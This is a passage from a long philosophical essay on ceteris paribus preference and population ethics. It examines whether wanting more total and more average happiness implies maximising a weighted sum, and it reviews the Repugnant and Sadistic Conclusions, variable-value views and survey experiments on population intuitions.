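| No coat, rain | No | No | No |
| Coat, no rain | Yes | Yes | No |
| No coat, no rain | No | No | Yes |

Only the two outcomes with rain differ in "coat" and agree in the last two columns, so whenever everything else is equal, it is raining, and wearing a coat becomes a goal. If we define the last two attributes using rain instead of its absence, going without a coat becomes a goal. (Wellman and Doyle's version also includes whether the person's dog has fleas, which makes no difference to the coat.) They prove more generally that if some framing makes neither a statement nor its opposite a strict goal, then either the agent doesn't care about it in any framing, or one framing makes the statement a goal and another makes its opposite a goal.

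Wellman and Doyle also claim that if a framing allows every combination of its attributes, any goal in it remains a goal in all other framings. This seems too strong. The self-effacing agent is a counterexample if its own happiness can be only 5 or 6, while other people's can be any whole number. Every combination is then possible, and with others' happiness fixed the agent prefers 6 to 5. The list "own, total" describes the same outcomes, but with the total fixed the agent prefers 5 to 6. So a preference can reverse even when the original list allows every combination and its attributes don't interact.

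The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson takes a different approach in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences* (2001), where he recalls telling his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant that any round table would be better for their living room than any square table of about the same height, wood, finish and price. He did not mean to hold everything else in the universe fixed. That would require the preference to survive in every possible world, and very few preferences would pass that test. Most people would rather have cholera than cancer, for example, but not in a possible world where cholera is incurable and cancer is easy to cure.

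In an earlier paper, *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996), Hansson therefore replaces possible worlds with alternatives that are complete only in context, which settle every question under discussion and leave the rest open. A separate function selects the relevant pairs of alternatives. You prefer p to q, other things equal, if in every selected pair you prefer the alternative with p. Hansson suggests that the selection could depend on how similar the alternatives are.

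For own and total happiness, the answer depends on this function. If it pairs (6, 50) with (5, 50), the self-effacing agent wants to be happier. If it pairs (6, 50) with (5, 51), the agent doesn't. Similarity seems to favour the first pair, because a world where you are a little less happy and everyone else is just as happy is closer to the actual world than one where a stranger is also a little happier to make up for it. This may be why people naturally think of other people's happiness, rather than the total, as fixed.

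"Other things equal" also has an ordinary use that doesn't require anything to be equal. Van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2008), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, distinguish "all other things being equal" from "all other things being normal". The man who likes red wine may mean only that he prefers it under normal conditions, when nobody has poisoned it. Someone who wants to be happier, other things equal, may similarly mean that they want this in the usual case, where their happiness costs other people little. That is sensible, but it doesn't imply either the certainty condition or the expectation condition, because both also cover unusual cases.

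Van Benthem and colleagues propose a logic for the "equal" reading in which each statement of preference names the set of things that stay the same. This seems a good habit for anyone who reports what an agent wants. The statements "the survivor prefers more water with food fixed" and "the survivor is indifferent to water with days fixed" are both true and don't conflict.

### What could justify a list

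One way to get a list is to ask the agent, but this works poorly for people because they mix up means and ends. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime, and who may take a moment to realise that they want less crime for the sake of people's lives and happiness. A list of means is likely to fail the expectation condition, because means to the same end often interact, as food and water do.

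We could instead look for the ends behind the means. Economists often describe preferences over bundles of goods, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* points out that whether you prefer a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether you want warmth, a shelter or a sculpture. Wellman and Doyle make a similar suggestion about the raincoat. If we list "I am dry", we can tell which way the preference goes without knowing the weather. We take the same kind of step when we replace food and water with days survived.

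It is hard to know when to stop changing the list of values, since we could eventually end up listing only u. A reasonable restriction is to include only values that we can measure without looking at the agent's choices. We can use a calendar to count the days the survivor lived. It is much less clear how we could establish that the agent's own happiness should count only up to ten times that of other people, except from the preferences we were trying to explain.

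This restriction excludes u, but it doesn't exclude "days minus food", which we could measure with a calendar and a set of scales. To exclude that, we also need some reason to believe that the agent cares about each item, independent of the choices we are about to test. We usually have plenty of this kind of evidence for people, such as what they say, what they enjoy and what other people care about, but we may have very little for an unfamiliar agent.

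Even with both restrictions, more than one list can be reasonable. "Own, others" and "own, total" both consist of things that we could in principle measure and that some people care about, so we have to choose between them according to what we want to know. If we want to know whether an agent maximises a weighted sum of its own happiness and the total, the list is "own, total", and an agent that fails with that list still fails even if it would have passed with another. The self-effacing agent does maximise a weighted sum of the two, but one of the weights is negative, so it doesn't want both of them in the sense that the theorem requires.

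Someone who uses Nisan's theorem as advice has more freedom, because they can write their own list. They should then consider each item with the rest of that list held fixed, but only on average. When the item is their own welfare, they should ask whether they would accept a gain that reduces strangers' welfare by the same amount. If they wouldn't, they can replace "everyone's total welfare" with "everyone else's total welfare" before going any further.

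## Total and average happiness

Nisan's list also contains everyone's average welfare, which overlaps with the total even more closely than your own welfare does. If N is the number of people, T their total happiness and A their average happiness, then

T = N·A

N counts everyone who ever lives, including those who die early, and each person's happiness covers a whole lifetime. If A covered only the people alive at one time, an agent could raise it by painlessly killing anyone below the average. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, use lifetime levels for this reason.

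### When every option has the same number of people

Suppose every option contains exactly 10 people. T is then ten times A, and the expected total of any lottery is ten times its expected average, so two options can't differ in one without differing in the other. Any agent therefore meets the certainty condition and the expectation condition trivially, as the shelter did with dogs and paws, even an agent that wants everyone to be miserable.

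Greaves makes a similar point about ethics in *Population axiology*. Even if we decide that happiness simply adds up when the population is fixed, we still have to choose between total happiness, average happiness and many compromises between them, because they all rank outcomes the same way in those cases.

Even when a choice doesn't affect the size of the population, an agent that maximises average happiness and one that maximises total happiness can choose differently if they don't know that size. Suppose a settlement has either 10 or 90 people, with equal probability. One programme makes everybody happier by 4 if the settlement is small and does nothing if it is large. Another makes everybody happier by 1 if it is large and does nothing if it is small. The first adds 2 to the expected average and 20 to the expected total, while the second adds 0.5 to the expected average and 45 to the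 expected total. The agent that maximises the average therefore picks the first programme, and the one that maximises the total picks the second.

### Number and average as food and water

When N can vary, an agent that maximises T treats the number of people and their average happiness as the survivor treats food and water. It maximises expected average happiness when 10 people are guaranteed, and the expected number of people when an average of 5 is guaranteed, but it doesn't maximise a weighted sum of the two.

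Suppose the agent can choose between 10 people at happiness level 5 for certain and a gamble with equal chances of 1 person at level 14 and 19 people at level 1. The expected number of people is 10 either way, and the gamble raises the expected average from 5 to 7.5. The expectation condition for the list "number, average" therefore requires the gamble. But the agent refuses it because it combines high happiness with few people and low happiness with many, which lowers the expected total from 50 to 16.5.

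Unlike an amount of food or water, average happiness can be negative, if many lives are bad enough. If the average is fixed at −2, an agent that maximises the total wants as few people as possible. The agent therefore meets the certainty condition for "number, average" only if the average is always positive.

### Choices that separate the total from the average

The table shows four choices where the two agents can differ. In the third, Adam and Eve are alone in the world at level 100 and can create a hundred people at level 99 without affecting their own happiness. This case comes from *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* (Sider 1991), which takes it from Parfit. The fourth uses figures from Blackorby and colleagues.

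| Options | Total | Average | Maximiser of the total | Maximiser of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 6, or 20 at 6 | 60 or 120 | 6 in both | Picks 20 people | Indifferent |
| 10 people at 6, or 5 at 12 | 60 in both | 6 or 12 | Indifferent | Picks 5 people |
| 2 people at 100, or the same 2 and 100 more at 99 | 200 or 10,100 | 100 or 99.02 | Adds the hundred | Doesn't add them |
| 2 people at 6 and −14, or the same 2 and one more at −2 | −8 or −10 | −4 or −3.33 | Doesn't add the third | Adds the third |

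The first choice holds the average fixed and the second holds the total fixed. These are the cleanest tests in theory, but in each, one agent is indifferent and might pick either option. In the last two choices, the two agents strictly prefer different options.

The last two also give bounds on the weights of an agent that maximises a weighted sum of T and A. Creating the hundred people raises the total by 9,900 and lowers the average by about 0.98, so an agent that declines to create them must give A at least 10,098 times the weight of T. Adding the third person in the last row lowers the total by 2 and raises the average by two thirds, so an agent that adds them must give A at least three times the weight of T.

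Both choices also feature in standard objections to maximising the average. Sider thinks that if Adam and Eve created people with excellent lives, this surely wouldn't be wrong merely because those lives were slightly worse than their own. And adding a person with a bad life because others are even worse off seems hard to defend.

### People whom the choice doesn't affect

We can also separate the two agents by changing the happiness of somebody whose level is the same in every option. Blackorby and colleagues adapt another of Parfit's examples. A parent, whose level is 6 either way, can spend money on a disabled child, who then has a level of 5. Or the parent can have a second child and spend the money on that one, which gives the first child 0 and the second child 6. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who died long ago.

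The family's total is 11 with one child and 12 with two, so an agent that maximises the total prefers two children, whatever Euclid's life was like. If Euclid's level was 4, the average over everybody is 5 with one child and 4 with two. If it was −10, the average is 1/3 with one child and 1/2 with two. An agent that maximises the average therefore prefers one child in the first case and two in the second.

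Any positive weight on the average has this effect for some choices. An agent that maximises T + A prefers one child if Euclid's level was above 4 and two if it was below. Sider discusses a similar argument by James Hudson, in which the happiness of the ancient Egyptians determines whether it is right to create a happy hermit who will never meet anyone. Sider and Hudson find this absurd, but it gives an observer a useful test, because an agent whose choice depends on Euclid's level can't be maximising the total.

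The test needs a large enough change to Euclid's level, or to the number of people like Euclid. If a vast number of people exist whatever the agent does, and their average is m, adding one person at level c to a population of N changes the average by about (c − m)/N. An agent that maximises the average will add people above m but not those below it, much as if it were maximising T − m·N, where T is the total. If m is close to 0, its decisions about small changes will look like those of an agent that maximises the total.

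### An agent that cares about both

Suppose an agent prefers a higher total when the average is the same, and a higher average when the total is the same. In the table, it picks 20 people over 10 in the first row and 5 people over 10 in the second. Does it maximise a weighted sum of the total and the average?

We can offer the agent either 10 people at level 10 for certain, or a gamble with equal chances of 1 person at level 30 and 170 people at level 1. Both options have an expected total of 100, but the expected average is 10 for the certain option and 15.5 for the gamble. The expectation condition therefore requires the agent to take the gamble. An agent that maximises T + A does take it, because its expected T + A is 115.5 with the gamble and 110 with the certain option.

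Someone could reasonably refuse, since the gamble leaves either a single person or 170 people whose lives are hardly better than nothing. The critic in the 2013 comments suggested a utility function that does refuse:

u = atan(A) + atan(T)

The function atan is the arctangent, which rises steeply near 0 and then flattens, approaching but never reaching π/2 (about 1.57). The certain option has an expected utility of 3.03 and the gamble has 2.71.

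This refusal is due to scale, not interaction. The agent is cautious about the average even when the total is certain. With the total fixed at 60, it prefers 10 people at 6 to an even chance of 5 people at 12 or 60 people at 1, although the gamble has a higher expected average (6.5). So it also fails the certainty condition.

But the agent passes the matching test. It assigns the same utility to an even chance of 10 people at 6 or 10 at 12 as to an even chance of 5 people at 12 or 20 at 6. Both gambles offer totals of 60 and 120 and averages of 6 and 12, and differ only in which total comes with which average. If we replace T and A on the list with atan(T) and atan(A), the agent maximises their sum and meets both conditions. The gamble with 1 or 170 people then no longer looks like an improvement, because it is worse on both new values.

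A weighted sum of the total and the average has an odd property that is easier to see if we write it in terms of N:

c1·T + c2·A = (c1·N + c2)·A

When N is small compared with c2/c1, the bracket hardly changes as people are added, so the agent behaves almost as if it maximised the average. When N is large, c2 hardly matters and the agent behaves almost as if it maximised the total. With equal weights, a few dozen people are enough for this.

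### The Repugnant Conclusion

Utilitarians noticed long ago that maximising total happiness and maximising average happiness favour different populations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, Henry Sidgwick pointed out that utilitarian principles favour letting a population grow beyond the size at which average happiness is highest. Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is the extreme case. In his original version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) quotes, the smaller and happier population has at least ten billion people.

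For a weighted sum of total and average welfare, the arithmetic supports Nisan's claim that the conclusion is difficult to avoid. Suppose ten billion people live at level 100, and compare them with M people at level 0.01. The larger population has the higher score if

0.01·c1·M + 0.01·c2 > 1,000,000,000,000·c1 + 100·c2

If the weights are equal, M has to be just over 100 trillion. Making c2, the weight on the average, a billion times c1, the weight on the total, only raises this to about 110 trillion. The larger population's average can be lower by at most 100, but its total grows without limit as M increases, so a large enough M gives it the higher score under any positive weight on the total.

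An agent that gives no weight to total happiness avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but prefers one person at happiness level 101 to ten billion people at 100. The critic described the available outcomes as the "repugnant conclusion" or a "blissful solipsist", a very happy person with nobody else around.

However, Nisan's claim needs the weighted sum, which follows only if the agent meets the expectation condition. Anyone who refuses the gamble with 1 or 170 people doesn't meet it. The critic's sum of arctangents increases with both the total and the average, yet it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. A population of ten billion people at 100 has a utility of 3.13. A population at 0.01, however large, can never have more than about 1.58, because atan(T) can't exceed about 1.57.

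The arctangents lead to a different problem. The agent prefers one person at level 1,000, with a utility of 3.140, to ten billion people at level 100, with a utility of 3.132. A total of 1,000 already puts atan(T) within 0.001 of its upper limit, so more people can add almost nothing to it.

The preference also depends on the unit of happiness. If the unit is a thousand times larger, the same choice is between one person at 1 and ten billion people at 0.1. The utilities are then 1.57 and 1.67, so the agent prefers the ten billion. Anyone who proposes this formula therefore has to say what one unit of happiness is. A weighted sum of T and A doesn't have this problem, since changing the unit multiplies both by the same number.

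### More of both can mean adding bad lives

The critic's example shows that you can want more of both values and avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, if you only want them in the everyday sense. But Blackorby and colleagues prove that wanting both in this sense still sometimes means favouring the addition of a person whose life is not worth living, even if this affects nobody else. Their proof covers any principle on which a population's value increases with both its average and its total happiness, as Carter proposed.

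Suppose a population's total happiness is negative. Adding a person at level 0 leaves the total unchanged and raises the average, which counts as an improvement. If value changes gradually, adding a person slightly below 0 must also be an improvement. For example, two people at 6 and −14 have a total (T) of −8 and an average (A) of −4, so T + A is −12. Adding a person at −0.5 lowers the total to −8.5 but raises the average to about −2.83, so T + A rises to about −11.33.

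The meaning of "a higher average with the same total" therefore depends on the sign of the total. If the total is 60, it means fewer people with better lives, but if the total is −8, it means more people with bad lives, such as eight people at −1 instead of two at −4. Readers of Nisan's list who agree that they want higher average welfare, other things equal, are probably thinking only of the first case.

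### Variable-value views

A more developed way to combine the total and the average gives extra people less weight as the population grows. In Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, the starting point is that many of us think population increases are worth more when there are few people than when there are many. Sider reports an analogy that Hurka draws with animals: we go to great lengths to save the last few members of an endangered species, simply because there are so few of them. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng later stated a version of the view as a formula. Greaves writes such views as

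value = A·g(N)

where g increases with the number of people but levels off below some limit. If g(N) were N, we would have the total, and if it were constant, we would have the average.

Take g(N) = 100·N/(100 + N), which never reaches 100. The value of a population is then

V = 100·T/(100 + N)

V ranks populations by the average happiness they would have if we added a hundred imaginary people at level 0. In a small population, the imaginary people make up most of the denominator, so V behaves like the total. In a large one, they barely change the denominator, so V behaves like the average. By contrast, a weighted sum of the total T and the average A behaves like the average when the population is small.

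This formula handles the earlier cases fairly well. Creating the hundred people raises the value of Adam and Eve's world from 196 to 5,000. Ten billion people at 100 have a value of almost 10,000, while no number of people at 0.01 can reach a value of 1. The view therefore avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. One person at 1,000 has a value of only 990, although one person at 10,100 would be better than any number of people at 100.

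V also increases with both T and A, so it is another counterexample to Nisan's claim in the everyday sense. These views rank populations, not lotteries, but Blackorby and colleagues note that we can extend them to uncertain choices. An agent that maximises expected V fails the matching test. An even chance of 10 people at 6 or 10 at 12 is worth 81.8, while an even chance of 5 people at 12 or 20 at 6 is worth 78.6. The total and the average therefore interact for this agent, and rescaling V cannot turn it into a sum of the two.

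The view also has drawbacks. Suppose 900 people live at level 100, which gives a value of 9,000. Adding one person at −100 lowers it to 8,981, while adding a hundred people at 50 lowers it to 8,636. If the agent has to do one or the other, it creates the person with the terrible life. This is an example of what population ethicists call the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with bad lives is sometimes better than adding people with good ones.

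Other formulas have the same result. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, study principles that rank populations of equally happy people by f(N)·(A − γ), where f never decreases and γ is a fixed reference level. Such a principle avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if γ is positive or f has an upper limit. They prove that it then implies the Sadistic Conclusion, provided that a few unusual lives always become negligible once enough people live at some other level.

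A weighted sum with positive weights on T and A has f(N) = c1·N + c2 and γ = 0. Since this f has no upper limit, we get the Repugnant Conclusion again. We also get the Sadistic Conclusion. If we start with the same 900 people, T + A is about 90,099 after we add one person at −1, but only 90,059 after we add 900 people at 0.01.

Blackorby and colleagues also object that a variable-value view has to treat certain absolute numbers as morally important. Our formula counts a population as small if it is well below 100, and it is hard to say why the number should be 100 and not a million.

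Sider's own formula, geometrism, avoids both conclusions. It ranks the people with good lives from happiest to least happy, then divides the first person's happiness by 1, the second's by r, the third's by r², and so on, where r is slightly above 1. It ranks people with bad lives separately, starting with the worst off. If r is 1.1, the total value of any number of people at happiness level k is below 11·k, which rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. Adding a person with a good life always increases the total value.

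But geometrism gives the happiest people the most weight. In an example from Greaves, Jim is at 100 and Bob at 20. With r at 1.1, this outcome is worth about 118.2, while both of them at 61 would be worth about 116.5. The agent picks the unequal option although it has a lower total and a lower average. This choice between two equally large populations shows that the agent maximises neither the total nor the average nor any increasing function of the two. Sider offered geometrism only to show that one could avoid Hudson's original argument, and didn't recommend it.

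### The level at which an added person makes no difference

We can compare all these agents by how happy an extra person must be for the agent to be indifferent to whether that person exists, if nobody else is affected. Blackorby and colleagues call this the critical level. It is always 0 for an agent that maximises the total, and equals the current average for one that maximises the average. The table lists the critical level for two populations that both have an average of 10. The last agent maximises T − 2·N, which is the same as subtracting 2 from each person's happiness before adding the results.

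| The agent maximises | Critical level with 10 people | Critical level with 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 10 |
| T + A | 0.83 | 0.001 |
| V = 100·T/(100 + N) | 0.91 | 9.90 |
| T − 2·N | 2 | 2 |

With 10 people, an agent that maximises T + A is almost impossible to tell apart from one that maximises V. With 10,000, the agent that maximises T + A will add practically anyone whose life is worth living, while the agent that maximises V will add only people nearly as happy as the average. To identify the agent, an observer therefore has to measure its critical level for populations of different sizes.

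A positive critical level that stays the same for every population avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because it implies that adding people whose lives are barely worth living makes things worse. Blackorby and colleagues defend views of this kind, called critical-level utilitarianism, mainly because the happiness of long-dead people such as Euclid doesn't affect how these views rank our choices. If we also want to ignore people whom a choice doesn't affect, and we accept a few basic axioms, we have to use a constant critical level, although we may first rescale each person's happiness to give priority to the worse off.

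Such views also lead to the Sadistic Conclusion. With a critical level of 30, one person at −30 counts as −60 and four people at 10 count as −80, so adding the one miserable life is better than adding the four happier ones. Greaves describes the resulting dilemma. If the critical level is low, a vast population just above it will still be better than a smaller, very happy one, which is nearly as repugnant as before. If it is high, the agent will think many good lives make the world worse.

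An agent with a positive critical level doesn't want a higher total in the everyday sense. If the average is fixed at 1 and the agent maximises T − 2·N, each extra person raises the total by 1 but lowers T − 2·N by 1.

### Where zero lies on the scale

The total has a meaning only if we know which level of happiness counts as 0. By convention, 0 is a neutral life and lives above it are worth living. If we decide that the neutral level is k units higher than we thought, each person's happiness falls by k on the new scale. The average falls by k in every option, so comparisons between averages stay the same. The total falls by k·N, where N is the number of people, so which option has the higher total can change if the options differ in N.

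For example, 10 people at happiness level 6 and 5 people at level 12 both have a total of 60. If the neutral level is 1 rather than 0, the totals are 50 and 55. An observer who thinks the totals are equal might see an agent choose the 5 people and conclude that it cares about the average. But an agent that cares only about the total, and puts the neutral level at 1, would make the same choice.

The effect can be much larger when the numbers of people are very different. In the choice between 10 people at 10 and an even chance of 1 person at 30 or 170 people at 1, both options had an expected total of 100. If we raise the neutral level by only half a unit, the expected total is 95 for the certain option and 57.25 for the gamble. Most of the loss comes from the 170 people, whose lives are now worth half as much. An agent that refuses the gamble may therefore be maximising the total on the new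 scale, even though it seems to fail the expectation condition on the old one.

As long as N is fixed and known, moving the neutral level doesn't affect any of these choices, so we can't infer the level from choices between equally large populations. We can't infer it from the people's own choices between gambles either, because the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't fix the zero point of each person's utility. We need a separate account of what makes a life neutral. Sider puts zero where a life is neither worth living nor worth ending, while Blackorby and colleagues put it where a life is as good as one without any experiences.

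Without such an account, we can't distinguish an agent that maximises the total from one with a positive critical level. Both might subtract 2 from each person's happiness before adding up, the first because it thinks a life at 2 is neutral, and the second because it thinks such a life is slightly good but not good enough to be worth creating. They would then make the same choices despite disagreeing about what makes a life worth living.

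## How people choose between populations and kinds of happiness

The 2013 commenter asked about the things that people intuitively think of as separate values, so people's actual choices matter. Psychologists and economists have asked thousands of people to compare populations, or to weigh their own happiness against other goods. The options in the main studies are guaranteed outcomes, not lotteries, so the choices can't test the expectation condition directly. They can show whether people want more of one value when the others stay fixed, and they can sometimes count against a weighted sum.

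### When only the total or only the average differs

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 people in the United States. In one, 789 participants compared two civilisations, one ten times as large as the other. For about half of the participants, everyone in both civilisations was equally unhappy, and for the rest, everyone was equally happy, so the average was the same and only the total differed. Participants then made the same comparisons for civilisations where every life was neutral. They answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger), with 4 for no preference. The table gives their mean ratings.

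| Lives | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

An agent that cares only about the average would answer 4 throughout. Participants wanted fewer unhappy people at every size, as an agent that cares about the total would. They also wanted more happy people, but only up to a point. On average they preferred a billion happy people to ten billion.

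The ratings for neutral lives suggest why. Total and average happiness are both zero in all of these options, so someone who cares only about those two values should be indifferent between them. But participants preferred 10,000 neutral people to 1,000, and a billion to ten billion, so they seem to have cared about population size itself. The ratings for happy populations exceed those for neutral ones by 0.47, 0.35 and 0.23. This comparison is rough, because the neutral ratings come from both groups of participants, but it suggests that the happiness of extra people still counted for a little even among billions. Caviola and colleagues had told participants that the civilisations had no problems with resources or overpopulation, and excluded those who said they hadn't assumed this. Several participants still worried about crowding in their comments.

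If we add the number of people to total and average happiness on the list of values, only lotteries can separate all three. Any two of them determine the third (unless the average is zero), as with food, water and days survived.

In another experiment, Caviola and colleagues kept total happiness the same in both populations. On a scale from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral, 825 participants compared 4,000 people at +60 with 6,000 people at +40, or 4,000 people at −60 with 6,000 people at −40. They also compared populations of millions and billions in the same proportions. With happy lives, the mean ratings were between 2.23 and 2.35, where 1 was a preference for the smaller, happier civilisation. With unhappy lives, participants preferred the larger, less miserable civilisation about as strongly.

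Many participants may not have thought the totals were equal. When asked, only 47% said they were equal, and more than a third gave one person's level as the total. Reassuringly, the pattern of choices was the same among those who answered every question about totals and averages correctly.

The totals are also equal only if 0 is neutral. In a later experiment, 159 of 622 recruits gave a wrong answer about how someone at level 0 feels, and 96 of them thought that such a person was extremely unhappy. Someone who reads the scale as running from misery at 0 to bliss at 100 might put neutral lives at 50. The 4,000 people at 60 then have a total of 40,000, and the 6,000 at 40 have a total of −60,000, so even someone who cares only about the total will choose the smaller civilisation. If as many people misread the scale in the experiment with equal totals, part of the apparent concern for the average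 came from them.

Earlier questionnaires by the economist Dean Spears gave similarly mixed results. *Making people happy or making happy people?* (Spears, 2017) found that people were, on average, more likely to choose a population when it was made larger. Many participants preferred a larger number of good lives if this lowered the average quality of life only slightly or not at all. Caviola and colleagues describe one of the questionnaires, which asked people to rank populations of "10 billion" or "many more", again as certain outcomes. When the lives were excellent, 46% ranked the larger population higher, but only 35% did when the lives were just good. When the lives were bad, 69% preferred the smaller population. Only 12% were indifferent to size when the quality of life was the same, so few people in this sample cared about the average alone. Some of these participants also mentioned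 overpopulation.

### When the total and the average agree or conflict

Caviola and colleagues asked 369 people how much better or worse one new person, either very happy or very unhappy, would make an empty world or a world of ten billion neutral people. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), ratings for adding the happy person (+100) were 5.64 in the empty world and 4.74 in the full one. Ratings for adding the unhappy person (−100) were 2.38 and 3.14, respectively. Each person changes total happiness by 100 in either world, so an agent that cares only about the total would rate the addition the same in both. Participants reacted less strongly in the full world, where one person hardly affects average happiness, which suggests that they also cared about something other than the total.

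Caviola and colleagues tested what happens when the two values conflict by asking another 213 people to compare 1,000 people at level 100 with several larger, less happy populations. They told some participants to follow their first reaction and others to think hard. In the table, ratings above 4 favour the larger population, which has the higher total, and ratings below 4 favour the smaller one, which has the higher average.

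| Alternative to 1,000 people at 100 | First reaction | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

No weighted sum of total and average happiness fits these means. An agent that prefers 100,000 people at 90 to 1,000 at 100 gains 8,900,000 in total and loses 10 in average, so it must give the average less than 890,000 times the weight it gives the total. An agent that prefers 1,000 people at 100 to a billion at 50 must give the average at least about a billion times the weight.

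However, a mean rating is not any one person's choice. Some participants may have cared almost only about the total and others almost only about the average. If the second group felt more strongly about a fall to 50 than about a fall to 90, the means could look like this even if everyone maximised some weighted sum. Each participant rated all five pairs and the data are public, so somebody could check by counting the individuals who preferred the 100,000 people at 90 but rejected the billion at 50. Each of them would either lack a utility function or fail the expectation condition for "total, average".

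A variable-value view, which gives extra people less weight as the population grows, fits the means better. In the formula V = 100·T/(100 + N), we can replace 100 with 435, which makes 1,000 people at 100 about as good as 100,000 at 70. V then favours the 100,000 people at 90 and rejects any number of people at 50. (Caviola and colleagues suggest instead that people require a minimum average, somewhere above 50.)

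We chose the 435 to fit these answers, so another experiment provides a fairer test. Caviola and colleagues asked 237 people to compare a population of 1,000 people at 100 with one that also contained 1,000 others at 10, 50 or 90. The two groups lived too far apart ever to meet. Participants who followed their first reaction gave mean ratings of 2.71, 3.11 and 4.17, and those who reflected gave 3.39, 3.86 and 4.48. On average, participants opposed adding the people at 10, opposed adding those at 50 less clearly, and mildly favoured adding those at 90. With 435 in the formula, adding a thousand people improves this population if they are above about 70, which agrees with all three results.

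The formula fails for unhappy lives. Another 245 participants compared unhappy populations, and on average they preferred a population of 1,000 people at −100 and 1,000 at −90 to one with only the 1,000 people at −100, although the extra people nearly double the total suffering. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of total and average would make the same choice if it gave the average more than 18,000 times the weight of the total. But when Caviola and colleagues asked in general terms whether it is good or bad for new unhappy people to come into existence if they are less unhappy than the current average, the mean answer was that it is bad. About 35% of these participants answered the general question according to total happiness and the concrete ones according to average happiness.

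Reflection also moved the answers towards the total in both experiments. Caviola and colleagues point out that participants could often read the average directly but had to multiply to find the total. So the preference for a higher average may be partly due to how the options were presented.

### Own happiness and other goods

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, wanted to find weights for an index of well-being. They listed 136 aspects of well-being and asked 4,608 people in the United States to make hypothetical choices between two options. The options were certain outcomes that differed in two, three, four or six aspects over the next four years. For instance, one option might rate "much higher" on how happy you feel and the other "somewhat higher" on your health. Participants had to imagine everything else was equal and say whether they preferred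 an option slightly, somewhat or much.

Benjamin and colleagues estimated weights by converting the ratings and answers to numbers between −1 and 1 and fitting a linear regression to the pooled choices. Each aspect's weight is its coefficient. "Much higher" counts as 1, so if one option is much higher on an aspect with weight 0.40 and the other is much higher on an aspect with weight 0.26, the predicted preference for the first is 0.14, the value of a slight preference on their scale.

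The table gives the weights for personal choices. The ranges follow from the weights of aspects that rank higher and lower.

| Aspect | Rank among 108 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Overall well-being of you and your family | 1 | 0.46 |
| Happiness of your family | 2 | 0.40 to 0.46 |
| Your health | 3 | 0.40 to 0.46 |
| Being a good, moral person and living by your values | 4 | 0.40 |
| Your satisfaction with life | 11 | 0.28 to 0.32 |
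| How much of the time you feel happy | 31 | 0.25 to 0.28 |
| How happy you feel | 39 | 0.25 to 0.28 |

People therefore wanted more happiness for themselves with other things equal, but gave their family's happiness about one and a half times as much weight. Benjamin and colleagues note that participants may have counted themselves as part of the family. In that case, part of the weight they gave the family was weight on themselves, as with the list "own, total".

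The weights also depend on the units. Each participant decided what "much higher" meant, and much better health may be a larger change than feeling much happier. The weights describe the pooled sample and may not describe any individual participant.

More importantly for the expectation condition, Benjamin and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that utility is a weighted sum for small changes. Almost any smooth utility function looks like a weighted sum over a small enough range, even that of the survivor whose days of life equal food times water. If the survivor has 3 units of each, an extra hundredth of a unit of either adds 0.03 days, so food and water seem to have equal weights. If the survivor has 6 units of food and 2 of water, the same amount of extra food adds 0.02 days and of extra water 0.06. A survey that measured the weights at only one of these points would not detect the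 interaction between food and water.

In a second set of questions, participants voted on policies that would affect everyone in the nation. The weights were similar overall (correlation 0.81), although freedom of choice rose to first place. But the policies did not change the number of people, so we can't tell from these votes whether participants cared about total or average happiness.

### How far to trust the answers

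Participants in these studies did not have to live with the results of their choices. Benjamin and colleagues found weights close to zero, or even negative, for social status, relative income and power over others, although much other research suggests that people care a lot about status. They suspect that participants reported the preferences they wish they had. That would make the answers less useful for predicting what people will do, though not necessarily for learning what they value on reflection.

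Small changes in wording can also matter. Caviola and colleagues asked 139 people what share of a population would have to be happy for its existence to be better than its non-existence, assuming the happy and unhappy experiences were equally intense. The mean answer was about 62%, or roughly 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one, while the most common answer was 51%. When asked instead at what ratio they would push a button to create a new world, people wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*. If people weigh suffering more heavily than happiness, an observer who gives the two equal weight would miscalculate the total they care about.

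The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to review the experiments on populations. In a summary, Reinstein calls the work a strong start but thinks it needs follow-up before we can be reasonably confident about people's intuitions in general. That seems right. Several experiments found that people give some weight to both total and average happiness, and this finding is probably reliable, but the exact rates at which people trade one for the other are not.

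### A direct test with three coin tosses

None of these studies tests the expectation condition, because none offers lotteries. An experiment with one question could refute it for "total, average". Participants choose between 10,000 people at level 20 for certain and a fair coin toss that gives either 5,000 people at 50 or 15,000 people at 10. The expected total is 200,000 in both options, but the expected average is 20 for the certain option and 30 for the toss, so anyone who meets the condition must take the toss.

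The expected number of people is 10,000 in both options, so the test still works if participants disagree about where zero lies. If a participant thinks the neutral level is 5 and not 0, the expected total falls by 50,000 in both options, and the two totals remain equal. Adding the number of people to the list also makes no difference, because the expected numbers are equal and the condition for the longer list still requires the toss.

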